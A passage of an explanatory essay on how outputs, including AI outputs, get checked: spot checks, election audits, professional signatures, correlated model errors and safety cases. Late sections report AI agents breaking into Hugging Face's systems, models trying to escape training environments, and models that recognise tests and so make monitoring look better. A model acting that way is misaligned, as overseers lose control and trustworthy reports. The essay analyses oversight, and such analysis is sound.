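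The best defence is to draw the sample only after the system has finished its real work, because it can't treat the chosen outputs differently if nobody has chosen them yet. This still doesn't prevent a small amount of sabotage. A single harmful reply among 10,000, like the one about baby formula, usually escapes a sample of 300. Ten harmful replies all escape 74% of the time, but a hundred all escape only 5% of the time. Random checks can therefore stop a dishonest producer from doing harm on a large scale, provided that inspectors recognise the harm.

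### Combining human and machine grades

Human grades are expensive, and machine grades are cheap but may be biased. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines them. A model grades every item, people grade a random sample, and the difference between the two on that sample corrects the model's total:

estimate = model's error rate on all items + average of (human grade − model grade) on the sample

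A grade is 1 for a bad reply and 0 for a good one. Suppose a model judge marks 6% of the utility's 10,000 replies as bad. Employees then grade 400 random replies and find 12 bad ones that the judge passed and 4 good ones that it marked as bad. The correction is (12 − 4)/400, or 2 percentage points, so the estimated share of bad replies is 8%.

The employees would also have found 8% from their 400 grades alone, but with a 95% confidence interval of about ± 2.7 points instead of ± 2.0. The judge narrows the interval because the employees only have to measure how often it is wrong. They would have to grade about 740 replies to get the same precision without it.

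The estimate remains valid even if the judge is bad, as long as the sample is random and the human grades are right. A bad judge only makes the interval wider. Florian Dorner and colleagues proved in 2024 that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of this kind can cut the number of human grades needed by more than half. The best models are therefore likely to need a lot of human grading, since few judges are more accurate than they are.

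Prediction-powered inference also doesn't show which replies are wrong. The utility can correct the ones the judge marked, but at these rates the judge passed about 300 bad replies that nobody has identified.

### When a sample certifies an election

A random sample can certify a claim about a whole batch if a few errors wouldn't make the claim false. The clearest example is the risk-limiting audit, which the statistician Philip Stark proposed in 2008 for elections with paper ballots. Colorado ran the first such statewide audits in 2017.

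Suppose machines count 100,000 ballots and report 55,000 votes for Ana and 45,000 for Ben. Misreading one ballot changes Ana's lead by at most two votes, as when a machine counts a vote for Ben as a vote for Ana. Her reported lead is 10,000, so if she did not actually win, the machines misread at least 5,000 ballots, or 5% of the total.

Officials draw ballots at random and compare each with the machine's record of it. If at least 5% of the records were wrong, 59 ballots would all match less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048), so officials can stop after 59 matches. If they find discrepancies, they draw more ballots, and if the evidence stays weak, they count every ballot by hand. When the reported winner is wrong, the audit has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full count, which corrects the result.

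This comes close to a certificate, because it takes little work and doesn't require anyone to trust the counting software. It works because each ballot has the same small effect on the result, so no single error can do much harm, and officials can calculate from the margin how many errors would matter. They also have the paper ballots, which show the right answer, and can count them all if the sample isn't convincing. But if someone has replaced the ballots, the audit will confirm the wrong result. The work also grows as the margin shrinks. If Ana leads by only 100 votes, 50 misread ballots are enough to change the result, and officials need to check almost 6,000. Georgia's 2020 presidential race was so close that officials counted all five million ballots by hand.

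Auditors can check some AI outputs the way they check an election count. If an AI system sorts 100,000 responses to a public consultation and reports that 55,000 support a proposal and 45,000 oppose it, checking 59 random responses could confirm the majority. People would have to agree on what each response means, which is harder with a letter than with a ballot. The audit also wouldn't show that the system had summarised people's reasons fairly, because that claim has no margin to test.

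### When do rare audits deter cheating?

Spot checks can also improve outputs that nobody checks, if the producer fears being caught. ISO says one purpose of its sampling plans is to encourage producers to maintain quality through the economic and psychological pressure of having batches rejected.

Game theorists have studied such situations as inspection games since the 1960s, when Melvin Dresher analysed how to monitor arms control agreements. Suppose a contractor uses AI to write engineering reports and has promised that a person will review each one. Skipping a review saves $20. The customer audits a share q of the reports, detects a skipped review 70% of the time, and charges a penalty F. Skipping doesn't pay if:

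q × 0.7 × F > $20

If the penalty is $2,000, auditing 1.5% of the reports is enough to deter the contractor from skipping reviews, but if it is $100, the customer has to audit 29%. If the customer only takes back the $20, even auditing every report won't deter the contractor, because audits miss 30% of skipped reviews.

If audits deter the contractor from ever skipping a review, they find nothing, and the customer will be tempted to stop paying for them. Suppose an audit costs $50 and catching a skipped review is worth $1,000 to the customer. Auditing is then worthwhile only if the contractor skips more than about 7% of reviews. If neither side can commit to a strategy in advance, the contractor ends up skipping about that share. In 1966 Michael Maschler showed that the inspector can do better by announcing a strategy and sticking to it. If the customer commits to auditing 1.5% of the reports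 whatever it finds, the contractor does best by reviewing them all.

There is good evidence that the threat of an audit affects how people behave. In a Danish experiment that Henrik Kleven and colleagues reported in 2011, tax authorities sent letters to randomly chosen taxpayers, warning that they might be audited. They declared more of the income that the authorities couldn't verify from other records.

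Random audits deter a party only if it expects them, can't predict which items they will cover, and can avoid the errors they look for. It must also care about the penalty and be able to pay it. A contractor with $1,000 in the bank won't fear a $2,000 fine much more than a $1,000 one. A party that could gain a million dollars from one false report may accept a small risk of almost any fine.

An AI system has no money to lose, and nobody knows whether a threat to shut it down or retrain it would influence it as a fine influences a company. During training, developers can penalise errors found by random audits, which may make the system more reliable even if threats don't influence it. But if audited tasks look different from the rest, the system may learn to be careful only on tasks that look audited. The company that deploys the system is usually a better target for a penalty, provided it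 is liable for what the audits find. The company can't prevent errors it doesn't know how to fix, but a large enough penalty gives it a reason not to use the system for work where those errors matter.

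## What does a professional's signature add?

A professional's signature makes a person or firm answerable for an output if it turns out to be wrong. The signature is an attestation, which is a statement by an accountable person or body that an output meets a standard. Unlike a certificate, an attestation gives the reader nothing to check. The reader relies on the signer, who has a reason to check the output because they could lose money, their reputation or their licence over a mistake.

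A professional can attest to outputs that have no specification. The water utility could ask an engineer to review and sign the AI system's recommendation to adopt the new corrosion inhibitor. The engineer can inspect the pipes, notice that the costs leave out extra water sampling, and judge whether the laboratory's test resembled real conditions.

Suppose a proper review costs the engineer $2,000 in time and lowers the chance of a serious mistake from 3% to 1%. If a serious mistake costs the engineer $500,000 when someone traces it to the review, and half of such mistakes can be traced, the review saves the engineer an expected 0.02 × 0.5 × $500,000 = $5,000. If an insurer pays everything above the first $50,000, the expected saving falls to $500, and the engineer would make more money by signing without reading. Most professionals also have a conscience, but liability alone may not be enough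 to motivate a proper review.

A professional's signature on a report shows that someone is accountable for it. Readers usually take the signature to mean that someone has also checked the report, which may not be true.

### What must each profession inspect?

| Signer (US rules) | What they must examine | What they can leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer sealing drawings | The design decisions, closely enough to control them | Drafting and detailed calculations, under supervision |
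| Lawyer signing a court filing | Whether facts and law support the filing | Research and drafting, but not responsibility for the result |
| Radiologist signing a report | The images | A trainee's first draft |
| Financial auditor signing an opinion | Enough evidence to support the opinion | Most of the testing, under supervision |

Engineers have the strictest rule about how the work gets done. In most US states, they may seal only work that they did themselves or that others did under their "responsible charge", which means direct control and personal supervision. An engineer who first sees an AI-generated design when it is finished, and seals it after a quick look, may break this rule even if the design is good.

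In 1981 two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. A late change to the steel rods had doubled the load on some connections. The engineering firm had put its review stamp on the drawings that contained the change, but nobody had calculated whether the connections would hold. Missouri later revoked the licences of two of the engineers.

Lawyers who sign a filing in a US federal court certify under Rule 11 that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their claims. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that the signer can't leave this to a trusted colleague. The American Bar Association applied the same principle to AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which tells lawyers to check AI-generated citations before filing them. For other work, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer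 who has already tested a tool on some of a client's contracts may not have to reread every contract it summarises.

Doctors have no single rule about signatures, and courts generally ask whether they took reasonable care. But Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, has a specific rule for scans. It won't pay a senior doctor who countersigns a trainee's report without personally looking at the images.

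Auditors of company accounts don't examine every transaction. They test samples and give an opinion that the accounts are fair "in all material respects", with reasonable but not absolute assurance. They must also look beyond the company's own files, for instance by watching staff count the stock and asking banks to confirm balances. In 1938, the drug company McKesson & Robbins turned out to have reported millions of dollars of stock that didn't exist. Its auditors had checked the paperwork but not the warehouses, and after the scandal American auditors adopted stock counts as a standard practice.

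Auditing is also one of the few professions in which someone regularly measures how often professionals sign without proper support. The American audit regulator, the PCAOB, found that auditors had signed without enough evidence for their opinion in 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024. It tends to select riskier audits, so the overall share is probably lower, and most of the accounts in the deficient audits may still have been right.

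### Invented court cases

The best-known failure involving AI is *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline. In 2023 one lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and another signed the document based on it without reading the cases it cited, six of which didn't exist. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The signature identified someone to hold responsible, but it hadn't led the lawyer who signed to check the cases.

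In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) recalls expecting the publicity to teach other lawyers to be careful. Since then, the lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin has built a database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, mostly fake citations. It contained 212 cases on 16 July 2025 (Jones, *AI Hallucination Cases*, 2025) and 1,545 on 4 June 2026 (*Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States (Vaquill, 2026). Between June and October it grew by about five cases a day.

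These figures don't give the share of filings that contain invented cases, because nobody has counted the filings that lawyers prepared with AI. Some of the growth may come from wider use of AI or from opponents and judges looking harder. Charlotin's count includes people who represented themselves and some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, but it misses invented cases that nobody noticed.

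Better tools haven't removed the need to check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research systems that retrieve real documents still gave false or misleading answers 17% to 33% of the time. Newer systems may do better. The library also describes a 2026 court rule that requires filings to verify that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate. The rule is more useful than a general promise of care because it requires a specific check that takes a few minutes per case. A program could check that the authorities exist, as with references in scientific papers, and leave the lawyer more time to read what the cases decided.

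A large firm's name doesn't guarantee a check either. In 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report on the computer system the government uses to penalise welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed references to works that didn't exist, and the report also included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in the corrected version that the team had used a language model. The government department said the recommendations hadn't changed, which may be reasonable, but only if they didn't depend on the false references.

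A partial refund is also a weak deterrent, like a penalty that only takes back what a contractor saved by skipping a review. Damage to the firm's reputation may deter it more.

### Do experts notice when AI is wrong?

Even a conscientious signer can miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent judgment. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions and made some wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of the mammograms with correct suggestions and 46% of those with wrong ones. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have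 been harder to classify.

A later trial, reported by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in 2025, did have a comparison group. In it, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. Half received correct advice on every case, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored about 85% and the second 73%. The doctors could have ignored the advice, and their training had covered the need to check it.

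Accountability can reduce this bias. Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 2000 that students in a simulated cockpit made fewer such errors when they expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Making them accountable for other parts of the task didn't help. The students weren't professional pilots, but the result suggests that a signature will do more good if the signer is accountable for accuracy than if their manager mainly measures speed.

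Liability can also push people towards an AI system's answer. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, members of the public acted as jurors in a fictitious case about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. When no AI was used, 56% sided against the radiologist, compared with 73% when an AI system had detected the bleed. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to agree with the AI system's warnings even when they look wrong.

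None of these experiments shows that experts with AI do worse overall, because researchers planted far more errors than a good system would make. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, an AI system decided which mammograms needed one radiologist and which needed two, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists using the system found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings than those working without AI. The system reduced the amount of material experts had to inspect, whereas many organisations use AI to produce more of it.

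### Twice as much code to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before anyone merges them. Ten months later, the average developer's monthly output had risen from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3.

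The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level but the number of reviewers only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%. The share with a reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half still received a person's approval without a comment. Automated reviews went from covering about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

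An approval without a comment is a kind of signature. The record looks the same whether the reviewer read the change carefully and found nothing wrong or only clicked a button.

The company's usual signs of quality barely changed. He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests that developers merged as flat, although it gradually fell from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

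A flat revert rate is good evidence against a sudden rise in changes that break the product at once, because users or automatic tests would expose those even if no reviewer had read them. It is much weaker evidence about faults that people discover slowly or not at all. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month, 20 of them are bad, and developers notice and revert 10, for a revert rate of 1%. Later the company merges 2,000 changes a month and 80 are bad, but developers notice and revert only 20 because they read less of the code. The revert rate is still 1%, but the number of bad changes left in the product each month has risen from 10 to 60.

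The real company may have had no such problem. Automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the lost comments may not have prevented many faults. He et al. acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code. The company could find out by planting known faults and counting how many get through, or by asking experienced engineers to re-examine a random sample of merged changes. Reviews also teach people how their colleagues' code works, and counting reverts or planted faults would not show whether that knowledge was disappearing.

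This was one company with unlimited AI budgets, but there is similar evidence elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few heavy users may explain it. Among "fleet operators", the developers with the most automated work, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% in a fixed group of active projects. They were therefore already getting fewer reviews than other developers before AI agents became common.

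*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in open-source projects, most pull requests by developers working with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors responsible for little of the existing code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, even though newcomers' changes most need a second reader. The pattern was reversed for changes that people wrote without AI.

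### Does the signer only take the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person with little control over an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone" when it fails. The person takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

For example, in 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's software hadn't identified her correctly, and Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking while the software was driving. The operator had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed the operator's inattention, but also Uber's failure to supervise its operators and guard against complacency. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided not to charge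 Uber. The conviction didn't correct the conditions that make inattention likely.

A hospital could put its doctors in a similar position by asking a radiologist to sign 200 AI-written reports in an eight-hour day. Even without breaks, the radiologist would have 2.4 minutes for each. The hospital could say that a doctor approved every report, although it would have been almost impossible for the doctor to check them all properly.

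Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, criticises rules that rely on this kind of approval. His 2022 paper reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee such algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms seem acceptable. He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. For the hospital, that could mean measuring how many planted errors radiologists catch at 200 reports a day before setting the quota.

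Green's criticism is strongest when the signer can't do the job. If the signer could do it but has a reason not to, better rules can make a large difference.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence for this comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India, where the law required many factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The factories chose and paid the auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator on a two-year randomised trial with 473 factories and published the results in 2013.

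Under the existing system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many reports gave readings just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors were inventing convenient numbers.

The researchers changed the rules for about half of the factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their reports were. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come only from finding more honest auditors. The factories also reduced their pollution.

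The researchers tested these changes together, so we can't tell from the trial how much each one contributed. But the trial does show that a signature can become much more informative even when the signer's qualifications and the wording above their name stay the same.

### What will AI auditors sign?

American states have started to write rules for auditing AI developers. In July 2026, Illinois became the first to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, SB 315, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. From 2028 they must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an auditor every year.

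Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with these duties, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor then signs to certify the results, but does not certify that the developer's models are safe. Suppose a framework lets the developer release any model that gives dangerous help with weapons in fewer than 20% of tests. An auditor could truthfully certify that the developer ran the tests and followed the rule, even if 20% is far too high.

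California passed two laws in September 2026. SB 813 tells a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks, but no developer has to hire one. The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't prescribe any statement for these organizations to sign about a model. It also specifies that the law isn't a state endorsement of any AI system, and that in a lawsuit over harm an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Under an earlier version, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if an approved body had certified the AI system, courts would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise. That presumption would have made the signature far more valuable to developers, and a lenient auditor more attractive.

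The other law, AB 1405, requires anyone who sells audits of compliance with the state's AI laws to register from 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), each audit report must include a signed and dated statement that the auditor followed the law's provisions. The signature therefore covers how the auditor worked, not whether the AI system is safe. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft because no objective standards existed for judging an auditor's quality, according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal. Registration at least gives the public a place to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules.

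At the federal level, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. It commits the companies to internal controls, a team that tests them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The auditor is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company itself decides how they are meant to operate. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page document endorsing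 a light regulatory approach.

Illinois has adopted some protections against biased auditing. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. California's SB 813 has a similar rule about fees. But in Illinois the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did, and an auditor who writes a harsh report might not be hired again the next year. The audit provisions don't require anyone to repeat the auditor's work. The developer can also stop the auditor from taking notes or keeping copies, which protects trade secrets but would make a later recheck harder.

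Illinois could borrow more from the Gujarat trial. It could assign auditors at random from an approved list, pay them from a fund that all the developers support, and send a second team to repeat some of the tests. Random assignment would be difficult at first, because few people have the expertise and many of them have worked for the developers. Repeating the work would be easiest for factual claims, such as whether the developer ran a test and what the model scored, which a second team could check much as one in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again. It would be harder for judgments such as whether a 20% threshold is low enough, because no instrument can measure that and two honest auditors might disagree.

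## Do several partial checks add up to strong evidence?

Several partial checks add up to strong evidence if they miss different bad outputs. If they tend to miss the same ones, each extra check adds little.

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of bad outputs. Out of 1,000 bad outputs, the first misses 100. If the second check's errors are independent of the first's, it misses 10 of those 100, so the two together miss 1%. But if it misses 60 of those 100, they miss 6%. The second check can have a 10% miss rate in both cases, so the individual miss rates don't determine the combined miss rate.

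Similar checks can all miss the same errors, and adding more of them won't catch those errors. For example, if 5% of bad outputs quote a repealed regulation that every reviewer believes is still in force, ten reviewers will miss that 5% just as one would.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several people write the same program separately. A computer would run all the versions and accept the majority answer. If each version failed once in 10,000 runs and the failures were independent, any two would fail together once in 100 million runs.

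In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a more thoroughly tested program.

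Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 inputs.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, to test whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer checked whether the angle between them was zero but forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so copying or a common teacher is unlikely to explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing removes unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

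Voting would still have helped. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. The paper's figures imply that if we pick three of the 27 programs at random, at least two of them fail together on about 37 inputs in a million, about a nineteenth as many. If failures were independent, that number would be about one, so a manufacturer who assumed independence would have underestimated the voting system's failure rate by a factor of more than 30. Knight and Leveson warn that other programs may give different results, since they tested only one small problem.

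### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Developers often use one company's model to check another's, partly in the hope that the two will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices would match a third of the time. In a larger comparison of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

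This 60% measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, while the 60% in the first example measures how often the second is wrong when the first is. The agreement rate matters most when people treat agreement as a sign that the answer is right.

Models from the same company shared more errors. More worryingly, so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of this overlap. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will count as sharing an error, and this would happen most often with accurate models.

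Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grader overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and underrated better models because it marked down correct answers to questions it had got wrong. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues measured how far models' mistakes overlap beyond chance and found that model judges favour models similar to themselves. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

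*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) suggests that the problem persists. In its test, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often didn't select it. Weaker models can outvote the best one, which explains part of the gap. But if 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right on more than 99% of questions.

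### How can checks be made more independent?

Checks are less likely to share errors if they use different evidence. Two models that read the same laboratory report may both accept an invented table of results, but a new measurement could expose it. Physical measurements are especially useful because they don't depend on the reasoning that produced the design or claim.

A different kind of reasoner can help too. A proof checker isn't affected by how persuasive an argument sounds, and an experienced engineer may remember a failure that nobody wrote about. But people who see a model's verdict first may accept it even when it's wrong, as some radiologists did with wrong suggestions about mammograms. So people should record their own judgment before they see the model's.

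An independent check can be worth adding even if it is fairly poor. In the first example, adding a second check with a 10% miss rate reduced the combined miss rate only to 6%, because the two checks' errors overlapped. A cruder check that misses 30% of bad outputs, independently of the first check, would reduce it to 3%.

Developers can plant errors to measure how often two checks miss the same ones. Suppose they plant 200 errors and each check misses 20. If the checks are independent, about two errors should get past both. If 12 do, the second check misses 60% of what the first misses. As with spot checks, this covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

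Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for any single cause that could disable several components at once, and then change the design, rather than relying on chance to make the components fail separately. People who combine checks can do the same by asking what single mistake would let a bad output pass every check.

### A safety case for a footbridge

Checks that test different things, such as a simulation and an inspection of a factory's work, are harder to combine. One way is to write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case states a claim, gives the evidence and explains why the evidence supports the claim. A good one also records reasons to doubt the argument, so that people can address them.

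Suppose an AI system designs a steel connector to attach the deck of a footbridge to its cables, and the bridge needs 400 of them. The claim is that the connectors will safely hold the deck for 50 years, with a load of up to 100 kilonewtons (kN) on each. The argument for this claim is that the design is strong enough and the factory makes the connectors as designed.

| Evidence | What it supports | Reason for doubt |
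|---|---|---|
| A simulated connector breaks at 310 kN | The design is strong enough | The simulation may describe the steel wrongly |
| Three real connectors hold 250 kN | The simulation is roughly right | The factory may have taken extra care with those three |
| X-rays of 60 random connectors show no cracks | The factory makes most of them properly | Up to about 5% of the 400 could still be cracked |
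| A licensed engineer seals the design | A competent person has looked for omissions | The engineer relies on the project's documents |

Some of these checks reduce doubts about others. The load test would probably expose a serious error in the simulation, and the X-rays make it less likely that only the three test pieces were sound. But the X-rays didn't cover every connector, and a few cracked ones could be dangerous. The builders could X-ray all 400, or show that the deck would stay up if several neighbouring connectors broke.

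However, all four checks assume a steady load. Suppose wind makes the deck vibrate once a second for a quarter of the year. Each connector then receives almost eight million small pulls a year, and repeated pulls can crack steel even when each is far too weak to break it. The simulation left out vibration, the test pulled each connector only once, and X-rays of new connectors can't show cracks that haven't started. The engineer compared the results with the steady load in the project's documents and found nothing wrong.

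If each check independently missed 10% of dangerous designs, only one in 10,000 would pass all four. But if 2% of dangerous designs are dangerous because of vibration, and none of the checks can detect that, at least 2% will pass, 200 times as many. Another strength simulation wouldn't help. The builders would need to measure vibration on a similar bridge, or pull a connector millions of times to see whether it cracks.

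### What critics say about safety cases

The best-known criticism comes from an official review of an air disaster. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger and that a careful one could have prevented the accident. He found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades, so they treated the work as paperwork to confirm this.

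The same thing could happen with the footbridge. If the builders start out believing the connector is safe, they will look for more evidence of its strength and may never ask whether the load is steady. Adding more tests would then make their document look more convincing without making it more reliable.

Attempts to express confidence in a safety case as one number have also drawn criticism. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed methods for calculating this confidence. They found that the methods could give implausible results, and that proponents usually supported them with an illustrative example instead of testing whether they worked in practice.

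Averaging confidence across checks is a deliberately crude method, but it shows what can go wrong. Suppose the builders are 95% confident in each of three tests but only 10% confident that the load is steady. The average of the four figures is 74%, even though the whole claim depends on the load being steady. If they add ten more strength tests at 95% each, the average rises to 89%, although they have learned nothing about the wind. Multiplying the figures would avoid this mistake, but it would treat the doubts as independent.

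Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod shows the danger of writing one badly. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep them, but recommended making them shorter and concentrating on the main dangers. He also suggested calling them "risk cases" to discourage authors from assuming the conclusion. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, requires authors to look for reasons their argument might fail and explain how they dealt with each one. Decision-makers can then use a number alongside the argument.

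Defenders can also point to cases where outside reviewers found problems. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that a model was incapable of scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues used Assurance 2.0 to examine it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, and raised substantive new concerns that affected its scope. This suggests that publishing an argument gives critics something specific to challenge. The review is weaker evidence for Assurance 2.0 itself, because Bloomfield, who co-developed the method, was one of the reviewers, and nobody compared their work with an ordinary review.

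### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Researchers had been proposing safety cases for AI for several years. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) set out kinds of argument a developer could use, the first being that a system is completely unable to cause a catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

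On 28 September 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI proposed applying the idea of safety cases during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation will be difficult. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover deployment.

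Each case has to cover how training discourages bad behaviour, how the developer confines the model, and how it monitors what the model does. 卜 describes the review process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone who didn't write the case looks for flaws in its argument and writes a "dissent report", which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

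The dissent report is a sensible response to the Nimrod problem, though its author still works for the company that wants to train the model. The three kinds of protection could also fail together. A model that recognises tests could make both the training results and the monitoring look better than they should. The guidelines address part of this by requiring developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set limits beyond which a run can't proceed.

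Shared errors matter more in some of these protections than in others. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how teams of the company's strongest models continually try to escape from the training environment. If those models and the model in training overlook the same hole, it does no harm until one of them finds it. But a monitoring model that shares the trained model's mistaken belief that an action is harmless may let the action through.

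An outsider can check only a little of this. The guidelines call for OpenAI to publish its findings after investigating a serious incident and to tell affected third parties as soon as possible. Anyone can read a published report, and a company whose systems an agent entered can say when OpenAI told it. But the public can't tell whether OpenAI left other incidents unreported.

Auditors could check more, because the guidelines give them enough access to verify the safety case. They could confirm that the dissent report came before the leaders' decision, and check the company's account of an incident against the tamper-proof records of agents' actions. If the company also kept reliable records of its alerts, auditors could see whether unanswered alerts paused the run. These checks would not show that the safety case's argument was right, for instance that the monitors would catch a kind of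 misbehaviour nobody had seen before.

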